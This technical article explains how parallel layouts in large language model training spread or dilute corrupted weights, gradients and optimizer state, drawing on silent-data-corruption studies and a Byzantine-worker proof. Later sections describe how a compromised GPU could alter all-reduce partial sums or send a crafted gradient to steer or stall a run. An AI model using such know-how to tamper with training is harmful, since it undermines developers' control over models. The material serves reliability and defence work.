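# How data, tensor and pipeline parallelism spread or erase a corrupted weight shard

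## How a training run is divided among GPUs

A large language model consists of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and engineers train each one on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU stores some of the weights, computes with some of them and exchanges numbers with other GPUs over fast links. The parallel layout is the plan for which GPU does what.

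Engineers choose a layout for speed and memory, but it also strongly affects whether a wrong value stays on one GPU or reaches thousands of others within a single step. A GPU occasionally holds or produces a wrong value, either because its hardware is defective or because someone has tampered with it. When hardware returns a wrong result without signaling an error, the fault is called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied it on faulty machines that a cloud provider had pulled from service.

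### Why one GPU is not enough

Storing 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes about 200 GB (*The Life of a Token*, 2026), and training needs several times as much again. NVIDIA's H100, a common training GPU, has 80 GB of memory. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, requires at least 102 H100s, not counting the memory for intermediate results.

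Finishing a large training run in a reasonable time takes more GPUs than fitting the model in memory does. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a single V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, would need about 288 years to train GPT-3. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, over 150 times as many as memory alone requires. A large run therefore usually has room for many copies of every weight, though whether it keeps them is a design decision.

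### One training step

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step starts with the forward pass, which feeds a batch of text through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights and passes the result, called activations, to the next layer. A formula then compares the model's prediction with the true continuation of the text and expresses the mismatch as one number, the loss.

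The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, an update rule called the optimizer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

A model with a single weight can illustrate a full training step. Its prediction is w·x, with w = 0.5, x = 2 and a correct answer of 3. The forward pass gives 1, so the squared-error loss is 4. The gradient is 2·(1 − 3)·2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.01, the simplest optimizer sets w to 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58, and the next prediction, 1.16, is closer to 3.

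Large runs mostly use something less simple. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1. (A correction for the first steps is left out.) The averages m and v are the optimizer state. They retain information from past gradients, so an update depends on more than the current batch. AdamW, a popular variant, also shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step.

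With many GPUs the step gains one more operation. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, an account of debugging at the AI company Adept, reduce training with a full copy of the model on every machine to three equations. In slightly altered notation, where a subscript i marks a quantity that differs from machine to machine:

gᵢ = f(inputsᵢ, targetsᵢ, w)

g = all-reduce(gᵢ)

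(w, s) ← u(w, s, g)

The function f is the forward and backward pass, s is the optimizer state, and u is the update. The middle line sums the machines' gradients and gives each machine the total. The last line has no i because every machine does the same calculation on the same numbers. This is the only thing keeping the copies of w equal, since no step in these equations compares them.

### What a run stores for each weight

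Most large runs use mixed precision, keeping some numbers in 16 bits and others in 32. The 16-bit formats (FP16 or BF16) make the matrix multiplications fast but are too coarse for the weight update. Near 1.0, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1.0 gives back exactly 1.0, and a thousand such updates would change nothing. The optimizer therefore updates a 32-bit master weight, in which small changes can accumulate, and the forward and backward passes use a 16-bit working copy rounded from it.

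| Number stored for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Working copy | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| Master weight | 4 |
| Adam's average of the gradient (m) | 4 |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient (v) | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives this count of 16 bytes per weight for FP16, and *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) repeats it for BF16. The working copies of GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take 3 GB, while training the model takes 24 GB. The estimate for Llama also fits this count, since 405 billion weights at 16 bytes each come to 6.48 TB, which 102 GPUs can just hold if each sets aside 64 of its 80 GB. *ZeRO* counts the master weights as part of the optimizer state, while the Aurora paper lists them separately. Listing them separately is more useful for tracing errors, because an error in a master weight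 has different effects from an error in a running average.

Sixteen bytes is a convention that some runs don't follow. For example, Chen and Zhu (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model with both the weights and the Adam averages in BF16 (*Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding*).

### How GPUs pool their numbers

GPUs exchange most of their data through collective operations, in which every member of a group takes part. *MSCCL++* (2025) defines the three that matter for weights and gradients. An all-reduce sums an array across all GPUs in the group and gives each GPU the whole sum. A reduce-scatter computes the same sum but leaves each GPU with only one piece of it. An all-gather does no arithmetic. Each GPU starts with one piece of an array and ends with the full array.

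An all-reduce can consist of a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. Suppose three GPUs in a ring have each computed gradients for the same three weights, a, b and c. GPU 0 has (1, 2, 3), GPU 1 has (10, 20, 30) and GPU 2 has (100, 200, 300). Each GPU can send only to the next one, and GPU 2 sends to GPU 0.

| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
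| After step 1 | 1, 2, 303 | 11, 20, 30 | 100, 220, 300 |
| After step 2 | 1, 222, 303 | 11, 20, 333 | 111, 220, 300 |
| After step 3 | 111, 222, 303 | 11, 222, 333 | 111, 220, 333 |
| After step 4 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 | 111, 222, 333 |

In step 1, GPU 0 sends its a, GPU 1 its b and GPU 2 its c to the next GPU in the ring, and each receiver adds the incoming number to its own. In step 2, each GPU passes on the partial sum it has just made, and the receiver again adds its own number. This completes the reduce-scatter, leaving GPU 0 with the total for b (222), GPU 1 with the total for c (333) and GPU 2 with the total for a (111). In steps 3 and 4, the all-gather, the three totals travel round the ring and each receiver overwrites its old value. Dividing by three gives every GPU the average gradient, (37, 74, 111).

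*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) traces the same ring with letters in place of numbers and describes it as the default all-reduce for data-parallel training in NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. On k GPUs, the all-gather takes k − 1 steps, according to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), and the reduce-scatter takes as many. Some systems instead send the numbers up and down a tree, which needs fewer steps, but *SpCCL* (2026) found the ring faster on arrays of both 50 and 512 MiB. The choice of method changes the path of each number and the order of the additions but, apart from rounding, doesn't change the sum.

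### Four layouts

The layouts are easy to compare on a toy model with four layers of 1,000 weights each, trained on four GPUs in batches of 32 text sequences.

**Replicated data parallelism.** Each of the four GPUs stores all 4,000 weights. It runs the forward and backward passes on 8 of the 32 sequences and computes its own gradient for every weight. An all-reduce averages the four gradients for each weight, and each GPU updates its own copy. The GPUs exchange only gradients. A replica is a complete copy of the model that processes its own part of the batch, and the data-parallel degree, D, is the number of replicas whose gradients the run averages. In the toy run D = 4. The drawback is that adding GPUs does not reduce the memory each one needs, which Rajbhandari and colleagues put at 120 GB for a model with 7.5 billion weights.

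**Sharded data parallelism.** Each GPU permanently stores only a shard, say 250 weights from each layer, together with their master weights and Adam averages. Only that GPU, the shard's owner, updates it. When the computation reaches layer 1, an all-gather gives every GPU the layer's full 1,000 weights. Each GPU applies them to its own 8 sequences, discards the 750 it does not own and goes on to layer 2. The backward pass gathers the weights again, and a reduce-scatter then sends each averaged gradient to the weight's owner. D is still 4, because four GPUs still process separate parts of the batch with temporarily complete layers. The two best-known versions are ZeRO, which also has settings that shard less, and Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP). *PyTorch FSDP* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes the latter, which is built into PyTorch. On 64 GPUs, full sharding cuts the memory needed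 on each GPU from 120 GB to 1.9 GB.

In **tensor parallelism**, each GPU again stores 250 weights of every layer, but these weights stay where they are. All four GPUs work on the same 32 sequences, each multiplies by its own slice of the matrix, and the group combines the partial results. Suppose an output should equal 2·0.5 + 3·0.1. One GPU holds the weight 0.5 and computes 1.0, another holds 0.1 and computes 0.3, and an all-reduce gives both of them the sum, 1.3. Only one GPU stores each weight, and the GPUs exchange activations in the forward pass and gradients of activations in the backward pass. The four GPUs make up one replica, so D = 1. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) makes an exception for the small weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and keeps a copy of them on every GPU in the group.

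In pipeline parallelism, the first GPU stores layer 1, the second stores layer 2, and so on, with each layer forming a stage. The batch is split into microbatches, for example eight of 4 sequences each, so that the second GPU can work on one microbatch while the first starts on another. Activations travel forward from stage to stage, and gradients of those activations travel back. If there is only one replica of the model, each weight is on only one GPU, and its gradient never leaves that GPU.

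### Large runs combine them

A large run normally stacks several of these. Narayanan and colleagues split each layer among the GPUs of one server, where the links are fastest, spread the layers over several servers as pipeline stages, and then replicated the whole arrangement. With t GPUs sharing each layer and p stages, one replica takes p·t GPUs, and a run of n GPUs has

p·t·D = n.

In a run on 1,024 GPUs with tensor-parallel size t = 8 and pipeline-parallel size p = 16, each replica of the model occupies 128 GPUs. The run therefore has D = 8 replicas, and any given weight is stored on eight GPUs, one in each replica.

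Sharding can reduce the number of stored copies of each weight. Zhao and colleagues describe a sharding factor F, the number of GPUs over which the run spreads one copy of the weights, so each weight has D/F stored copies. F = 1 is plain replication, F = D leaves one stored copy of each weight, and values in between give hybrid sharding. Chen and Zhu used hybrid sharding on 16 GPUs in four servers. Each server held one complete copy split into four shards, so every weight had four stored copies.

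A weight can have many working copies but only one master. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), pre-training of the A.X K1 model began on 1,024 GPUs with 16 pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism. Each stage therefore had 64 GPUs, and an ordinary weight had 64 working copies. The run also partitioned the optimizer's data over those GPUs. Such optimizers partition the master weights along with the averages, so the 64 working copies were all made from one master. A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The run distributed the experts over groups of eight GPUs. If those groups came out of the same 64 GPUs, as is usual, an expert's weights had eight working copies instead of 64.

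Engineers have not settled on a best mix. According to *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes PyTorch's own training system, sharding alone is often enough up to about 512 GPUs. Beyond that it adds tensor parallelism, usually over at most 8 GPUs, and above roughly 4,000 it adds pipeline stages. Ma and colleagues likewise report that a tensor-parallel group usually matches the accelerators of one server. In 2021 Narayanan and colleagues found their combination 70% faster than fully sharded ZeRO on models of 175 and 530 billion weights. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), by Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, reports the opposite result. Their method, which gathers weights shortly before each matrix multiplication, ran 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as a tuned recipe with pipeline stages, and they also used it to run a model with 2 trillion weights on 12,288 GPUs. The two results show that an engineer's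 reasons for keeping weights in place, or for sending them round at every layer, can change within a few years, but not that either layout is better in general, because the tests used different hardware, models and software.

Suppose one GPU in a run of that size holds a weight of 0.8 where it should be 0.3. The way the run is divided affects which other GPUs compute with the wrong number, and for how long.

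## Where a corruption enters the training step

An offset is the difference between a corrupted weight and its correct value. For example, a weight of 0.8 that should be 0.3 has an offset of 0.5. The offset alone doesn't determine what happens next, because the same offset can come from a flipped bit in memory, a botched update or a wrong gradient from another GPU, and each of these leaves a different set of GPUs with wrong numbers.

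Replicated data parallelism is the simplest layout for telling them apart. Take the toy run with a full copy of the model on each of four GPUs, and let one thing go wrong on GPU 2 in the course of one step. Once all four GPUs have updated their weights, the wrong values are in these places:

| Where the error enters | GPUs with wrong weights or Adam averages |
|---|---|
| Master weight in GPU 2's memory | GPU 2 only |
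| Adam average in GPU 2's memory | GPU 2 only |
| Working copy on GPU 2 | All four, identically |
| GPU 2's calculation of its local gradient | All four, identically |
| Adding up the gradients | All four, identically |
| GPU 2's optimizer update | GPU 2 only |
| Passing the finished sums round | One to three GPUs, identically |

Even if only GPU 2 holds a wrong weight, it affects the other GPUs in the next step. GPU 2 computes its gradient with that weight, and the all-reduce puts a quarter of the resulting error into the average that all four GPUs apply. The original offset stays on GPU 2, but all four copies take a slightly wrong step.

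Errors in the local gradient can arise anywhere in the forward or backward pass. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated GPU defects, distinguishes errors in activations, which training uses once and discards, from errors in weight gradients, which go straight into the weights. A wrong activation can still do lasting damage, because the backward pass computes gradients from it. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two models of about 130 million weights and, at 1% of the steps, flipped random bits in 100,000 numbers on one GPU. Errors in the queries and keys, which a model uses to compute how strongly each word draws on the others, hardly changed the loss at the time but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Errors in the feed-forward layers caused bigger jumps in the loss, which later clean steps gradually smoothed out.

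### The Adept investigation

Adept's 2023 account is still the best public description of tracking such an error through a training run. The loss in a large run became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero). The engineers restarted on the same machines from the last good checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. The loss curve looked the same as before, but the NaN came at a different step.

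This was suspicious but didn't prove that the hardware was at fault. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and in floating-point arithmetic (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), so two healthy runs rarely match exactly. The engineers therefore made the run deterministic, so that healthy hardware would reproduce every number exactly. The repeated runs now matched up to the first NaN, which still came at a different step each time. Then one run produced a loss slightly different from that of all the previous runs, instead of a NaN. Unlike a NaN, this error would have gone unnoticed without the exact reruns, and the engineers had to wonder whether it had happened in earlier runs too.

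The memory's error counters showed nothing unusual, so they concluded that a calculation was going wrong somewhere in the hardware. To find the faulty machine, they ran the deterministic job separately on each machine and waited for a result that differed. One machine produced a different result within 1,000 seconds. After they replaced it, training ran for weeks without a NaN.

Elsen and colleagues add a rule of thumb that an error usually shows up within 1,000 seconds, if it shows up at all, and almost never after 10,000. Later evidence doesn't support relying on it. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report on defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. When they replayed the calculations that had raised the alarm, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

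The Adept engineers next used the three equations for the local gradient, the all-reduce and the update to work out which errors they could catch during a run. If a local gradient is wrong, the sum is wrong, and every machine makes the same wrong update. The copies still agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and only repeating the calculation would. If one machine computes the update incorrectly, its copy differs from the others.

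A mistake in the update takes little compute to catch. At regular intervals, each machine reduced its weights and optimizer state to a checksum, a short number that is very likely to change if any of the data changes, and the machines compared checksums. This works only where machines hold duplicate copies, so it can't be used with full sharding. The engineers expected a single machine's checksum to differ occasionally, and it did. But they also once saw a third of the machines share one checksum while the other two thirds shared another. The checksums didn't show which group was right, and there was almost no chance that so many machines had independently made the same mistake.

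The explanation lies in the two halves of the all-reduce. In the first half, in the three-GPU ring of the previous section, GPU 2 makes a partial sum of 220 for weight b, and GPU 0 completes the total, 222. In the second half, GPU 0 sends the total to GPU 1, which passes it on to GPU 2.

| Fault | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 222 | 222 | 222 |
| GPU 2 adds wrongly and gets 250 | 252 | 252 | 252 |
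| 222 becomes 252 between GPU 0 and GPU 1 | 222 | 252 | 252 |
| 222 becomes 252 between GPU 1 and GPU 2 | 222 | 222 | 252 |

An error during the reduce-scatter enters the total before any GPU has received it, so every GPU gets the same wrong number. During the all-gather, each GPU passes on what it has received, so an error reaches every GPU further along the ring and none before it. On a ring of k GPUs, this can affect from 1 to k − 1 of them. The affected GPUs then apply the same wrong gradient and arrive at the same wrong weights, so the checksums fall into two groups.

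The explanation fits the pattern exactly but is inferred from it, and the Adept account doesn't mention tracing the fault to a particular link. Link errors are probably rare. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, another ByteDance study, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw no errors that arose in communication. They suggest that the links have several layers of error checking while the arithmetic units have few. But their detector mainly checks calculations, so it could have missed an error in transit.

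### Working copies and master weights

Whether a wrong weight lasts depends on whether the error is in the working copy or the master weight. Suppose GPU 2's working copy becomes 0.8 while the master weight is still 0.3. GPU 2 runs one forward and backward pass with 0.8. The optimizer then subtracts an update of 0.0001 from the master weight and gets 0.2999, which it rounds to 0.3008, the nearest BF16 value, for the next working copy. The 0.8 is gone after one step because the optimizer never reads the old working copy. But the wrong gradient from that pass has already entered every GPU's master weights and Adam averages, and rebuilding the working copy doesn't remove it.

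If the master weight itself becomes 0.8, the optimizer subtracts the same 0.0001 and gets 0.7999. The new working copy is 0.8008, and so is the next one, as long as the updates stay this small. More generally, let u be the update that all the GPUs compute from the shared gradient. A correct copy goes from w to w − u, and a copy with offset δ goes from w + δ to w + δ − u, so the difference is still δ. The calculation never compares the weight with its correct value, so plain Adam cannot remove the offset from one copy.

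In a run without separate master weights, such as Chen and Zhu's, the optimizer updates the same weights that the forward pass reads, so an error in one persists just as an error in a master weight does.

### Errors in Adam's averages fade

The optimizer multiplies the old value of m by β₁ and the old value of v by β₂ at every step, so an error in either average shrinks by that average's factor. An error e in v becomes β₂ⁿ·e after n steps. β₁ is commonly 0.9. The common default for β₂ is 0.999, but many language-model runs use 0.95, which makes an error in v shrink much faster.

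| Average | Half the error remains after | 1% remains after |
|---|---|---|
| m, with β₁ = 0.9 | 7 steps | 44 steps |
| v, with β₂ = 0.95 | 14 steps | 90 steps |
| v, with β₂ = 0.999 | 693 steps | 4,603 steps |

A very large error takes longer to become negligible, because even 1% of it may be far more than the correct value. Suppose v should be 0.000001 and a fault turns it into 1. The optimizer divides by √v, so the updates become a thousand times too small and the weight on that GPU practically stops moving. v returns to within a factor of two of its correct value after about 270 steps with β₂ = 0.95, or about 13,800 steps with β₂ = 0.999.

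If a fault sets v to zero instead, the next update is too large. For a weight whose gradient is the same at every step, that update is about 4.5 times its normal size with β₂ = 0.95 and about 32 times with β₂ = 0.999.

The error in the average fades, but the weight doesn't return to where it would have been. If the learning rate is 0.0001, √v is 0.001, and m on GPU 2 is too high by 0.01, the next update is too large by 0.0009, the one after that by 0.00081, and so on, for a total of 0.009. After 44 steps the error in m is almost gone, but GPU 2's master weight is 0.009 too low, and this offset persists like any other.

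Elsen and colleagues warn that a large gradient error could permanently damage the optimizer state. By the arithmetic above, a finite error always fades, though perhaps not before the run ends. Infinities and NaNs never fade, because multiplying either by 0.999 leaves it unchanged.

### What error-correcting memory covers

Data-centre GPUs store check bits with the data in their memory. With the usual code, the hardware can correct a single flipped bit. It can detect two flipped bits but not correct them, so the program crashes. This protects master weights, Adam averages and working copies while they are in memory.

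Error-correcting memory does not catch arithmetic errors. If a faulty multiplier computes 6 × 7 as 46, the memory stores 46 with the right check bits for 46, and a later read finds no mismatch. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) makes the same point about errors that arise in the datapath, the circuits that carry numbers through a calculation. Zheng and colleagues found direct evidence of this in ByteDance's defective GPUs, where the memory's error counts did not correlate with the wrong results. Google has responded by building a check into the arithmetic hardware. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) describe a unit that repeats a random sample of vector calculations in otherwise idle slots. It has found defective chips that all other screening missed.

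Memory protection can also fail. In one incident that Lei and colleagues traced, a GPU saved an intermediate value during the forward pass and read it back in the backward pass with one bit changed, an error that the error-correcting code should have caught but didn't. Zheng and colleagues, at the same company, write that memory is not a source of their silent corruptions. The two groups therefore disagree on whether such errors ever happen, but agree that they are unusual.

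Most accidental errors therefore probably enter through arithmetic, and most of the arithmetic in training is in the forward and backward passes. Of eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined, seven made errors in those calculations and one had the memory fault, though their detector mainly checks those calculations, so the sample leans that way. Adept's method misses errors in the local gradient, because they leave all the copies in agreement and the checksums equal. Elsen and colleagues hope that a chip that makes undetectable errors will eventually make a detectable one. That seems reasonable for a chip with a general weakness, but less so for one that fails only in a particular kind of calculation.

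### How often it happens

*Gemini* (2023), Google's December 2023 report on the first Gemini models, gave the first figure for silent data corruption in a large language model's training, an expected rate of one event "every week or two". In 2024 Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, a count that Ma and colleagues cite. With about 16,000 GPUs, that is one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives no new rate, but says that on earlier large runs finding the machine responsible could take many hours.

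In the newest count, from July 2026, Lei and colleagues confirmed 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run the size of Meta's would have one about every five days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure such as a NaN. Meta counted interruptions, so its total probably leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Its six incidents therefore compare better with those three than with the 18, and on that basis ByteDance's rate was lower than Meta's.

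Removing bad GPUs helps, since 13 of the 18 incidents fell in the first half of the period, but new bad GPUs keep appearing. In the ByteDance clusters, testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the defects that Zheng and colleagues tracked, and 40% emerged after about a year of use.

### When the cause is deliberate

All of these measurements concern accidental faults, which are mostly intermittent and depend on what the GPU is calculating. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU with a known defect, and only one run went wrong. In another test, the same GPU made errors only when the inputs to a matrix multiplication fell within certain ranges. The defect stays in one place on the chip, but which weights it damages depends on the calculations that use that part of the chip.

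These limits do not apply to a compromised GPU, meaning one whose stored values, calculations or messages an adversary can alter. The adversary can act at any point in the first table, repeatedly and at chosen times, including in memory and in messages, where accidental errors are rare. Error-correcting memory offers no protection because it guards against accidental changes to data and treats a deliberate write like any other. The checksum comparison assumes that each machine computes its own checksum correctly, which is reasonable for most defective chips but not for a compromised one.

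The published error rates therefore don't indicate how often or how severely an adversary would corrupt a run. Neither do simulations such as those of Tyagi and colleagues, who assume a single hardware defect per run because several at once would be unlikely by chance. But a corruption takes the same paths through the training step whether a fault or a person caused it. Under plain replication, a changed master weight is on one GPU, while a changed gradient reaches all of them by the end of the step.

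## Why a corrupted gradient reaches every copy under every layout

When several GPUs hold the same weight, engineers can find a damaged copy by comparing it with the others. Comparing gradients this way wouldn't help, because each replica reads different text and so even healthy replicas compute different gradients. The run simply averages them.

### One error, divided by D

Write gᵢ for the gradient that replica i computes. Every copy of the weights takes its step with the average

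g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_D) / D.

If one replica's gradient is wrong by e, the sum over D replicas changes by e and the average by e/D. With D = 8, if one replica's gradient for a weight is 0.8 too high, every copy receives an average that is 0.1 too high.

If three copies of a weight are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, a majority vote returns exactly 0.3, while the average is 0.47. But a vote works only if the uncorrupted copies match. Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*, found that gradients from different microbatches are often at right angles to each other, or even point partly in opposite directions, especially late in training, so a vote on them would produce no majority value.

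The layout changes which GPUs receive the average, but not the factor 1/D. In FSDP, a reduce-scatter computes the sum, as *Chopper* (2025) notes, so only the shard's owner receives e/D, but the next all-gather sends the updated weight to every GPU. In the hybrid sharding that Chen and Zhu describe, the GPUs in each server first sum their gradients, and an all-reduce then adds the sums across servers. Together, these steps sum the gradients from all 16 GPUs, so e/16 reaches all four stored copies.

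With tensor or pipeline parallelism, each GPU averages the gradient for its shard with the GPUs that hold the same shard in other replicas. In the earlier example of 1,024 GPUs and D = 8, e/8 reaches all eight GPUs that hold a copy of that weight. If the run has only one replica, there is no averaging, and all of e goes into the only copy.

### No weighted sum tolerates one bad worker

Dividing by D is some protection against an error of ordinary size. It is none against an error of unlimited size, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. They consider n workers, of which f are Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything at all. The run combines the workers' gradients V₁, …, Vₙ in a weighted sum, F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where no λ is zero. (In a plain average every λ is 1/n.) Then a single Byzantine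 worker can make F equal any vector U. The proof takes two lines:

Let worker n send Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Then F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁ + λₙVₙ = U.

For example, suppose three uncorrupted replicas have gradients of 1, 2 and 3. If the fourth replica sends −26, the average is −5. With more replicas, the corrupted value would have to be larger in magnitude, but BF16 can represent numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is large enough even for thousands of replicas.

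The proof assumes the bad worker has access to what the others sent. Without that access, it can't produce an exact U, but it can still dominate the sum. Defective hardware has no target, so the result describes the worst case under an adversary, not how faulty chips usually behave.

### Clipping limits the size of a step but not its direction

Most large runs limit the size of the gradient with gradient norm clipping. The norm is the length of the whole gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, the run multiplies every entry by τ/norm, which shortens the gradient to length τ without changing its direction.

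Suppose D = 128, the honest replicas' average gradient has norm 1, and one faulty replica sends a gradient of norm 12,800 at right angles to it. The run averages the gradients, then clips the average to a maximum norm of 1.

| | Part in the honest direction | Part in the faulty direction | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| After averaging | 0.99 | 100 | 100 |
| After clipping | 0.0099 | 0.99995 | 1 |

Clipping prevents an enormous step by scaling the gradient down to a normal length. But only about 1% of the clipped gradient comes from the 127 uncorrupted replicas, so the update loses nearly all of the batch's useful signal.

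If each replica clipped its own gradient to norm 1 before averaging, the faulty part of the average would have a norm of at most 1/128, or about 0.008. This would help against accidental faults, but a compromised GPU could skip the clipping. The threshold would also have to be higher than 1, because correct gradients from single replicas usually have a larger norm than their average.

The gradient norm can be infinite even if every entry is finite, because the square of 10²⁰ is already too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The clipping factor τ/norm is then zero, so clipping sets all the gradients to zero. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) observed this on a single GPU in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. They point out that in data-parallel training, one replica could this way discard the work of thousands of devices for that step. The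 optimizer would still move the weights, but only by the running average of earlier gradients.

### What Adam changes

Adam divides its running average of the gradient, m, by √v, so the effect of an error depends on its size relative to the gradients a weight usually receives. If a weight's average gradient is normally about 0.00001 and D = 128, an error of 0.00128 in one replica is still as large as the weight's normal gradient after division by 128.

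Adam limits how far a very large gradient error can move a weight. If the average gradient for a weight is a huge value G at one step, Adam's running average of gradients, m, becomes about 0.1·G, and its running average of squared gradients, v, becomes about 0.05·G² (with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95). G cancels, and the weight moves by 0.1/√0.05 = 0.45 times the learning rate, whether G is a thousand or a billion times its usual size. The error remains in both averages, so the following steps move the weight in the same direction, and the total comes to about 5.8 times the learning rate, or about 32 times with β₂ = 0.999. While v remains so large, correct gradients hardly move the weight.

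An error that recurs at every step is worse. If it always has the same sign and outweighs the correct gradient, m and √v both settle near e/D, and the weight moves in the wrong direction by about one learning rate per step. Making the error larger doesn't increase this movement, because Adam divides m by √v, which cancels the error's size.

In the clipping example, Adam partly restores the honest replicas' contribution to the update. If a weight has a steady honest gradient and the faulty gradient doesn't directly affect it, its update is only about 8% smaller after one bad step, because m consists mostly of earlier gradients. If the replica stays faulty, the updates shrink to about a twentieth of their normal size within 50 steps. They are nearly normal again after about 200 steps, because v adjusts to the smaller gradients too. With β₂ = 0.999, this recovery takes about 10,000 steps.

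Adam can't limit the effect of a corrupted gradient if v, its running average of squared gradients, overflows. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, one corrupted gradient made v infinite, the updates became zero, and training stalled. In a data-parallel run, all copies compute v from the same averaged gradient, so they would all stall.

### What a GPU can change in a ring, a tree or a switch

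In a ring all-reduce, a GPU sends its own gradient and also passes on sums that contain other GPUs' gradients. Each of the D GPUs in the ring starts the sum for one piece of the gradient, completes the sum for another and adds to the sums for all the rest. By the end of the reduce-scatter, each GPU has had a chance to alter every piece.

Adding d to a partial sum changes the average by d/D, just as adding d to the GPU's own gradient does, but limits on each replica's own gradient no longer help. In the three-GPU ring from the first section, GPU 2 should send 220 for weight b, the sum of GPU 1's 20 and its own 200. If it sends 200, GPU 1's contribution is lost, although GPU 2's own gradient is correct and would pass any check. A GPU that alters messages can therefore change more than its own 1/D share of the average. It also holds the sum of the other GPUs' contributions to the piece it completes,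 which is the knowledge that the proof by Blanchard and colleagues assumes.

Position matters more in a tree, because GPUs at the bottom send only their own gradients, while each GPU higher up adds the sums from below to its own. In a binary tree of seven GPUs, four handle only their own gradients, two handle sums from three GPUs, and the one at the top handles the total for the entire array. NCCL evens out the load by running two trees at once, each with half the data. A GPU at the bottom of one tree is usually higher up in the other.

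Some networks, such as those using NVIDIA's SHARP, add the gradients in the switches. Each GPU sends its own gradient and receives the finished total, so it never handles a partial sum. A compromised GPU can still send a wrong gradient but can't remove another GPU's gradient from the total, though a faulty or compromised switch can.

Projects that train models on volunteers' computers have had to think about this more than data centres have. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) uses a butterfly all-reduce, in which each participant collects one slice of the gradient from everyone, combines it and sends back the result. A participant can falsify only the total of its own slice, and a wrong total can be traced to whoever computed it. In *Agora* (2026), only nodes run by the operator, Pluralis, do the averaging, while contributors just send data. The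 system averages weights instead of gradients, but a contributor's wrong numbers still go into the average.

### Experiments with faulty arithmetic

The e/D rule is exact arithmetic, but we need experiments to measure how large e is on real defective hardware and how much it harms a model.

Ma and colleagues have the best evidence on real faults. They paired each of 15 defective machines with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that made the calculations reproducible, so any difference came from the defect. After every step they overwrote the defective machine's weights with the healthy ones, which isolated the gradient error of a single step. The error reached 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm on the worst machine but never exceeded 2% on most machines, even though individual values inside the calculation were sometimes wrong by factors of hundreds or more.

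They then let the errors accumulate. The weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine, while the loss curves stayed almost identical. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then drifted quickly. Most machines drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. The researchers argue that the error only puts training on a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate. If so, a smaller error wouldn't cause proportionally less drift, and dividing the error by D would be less reassuring.

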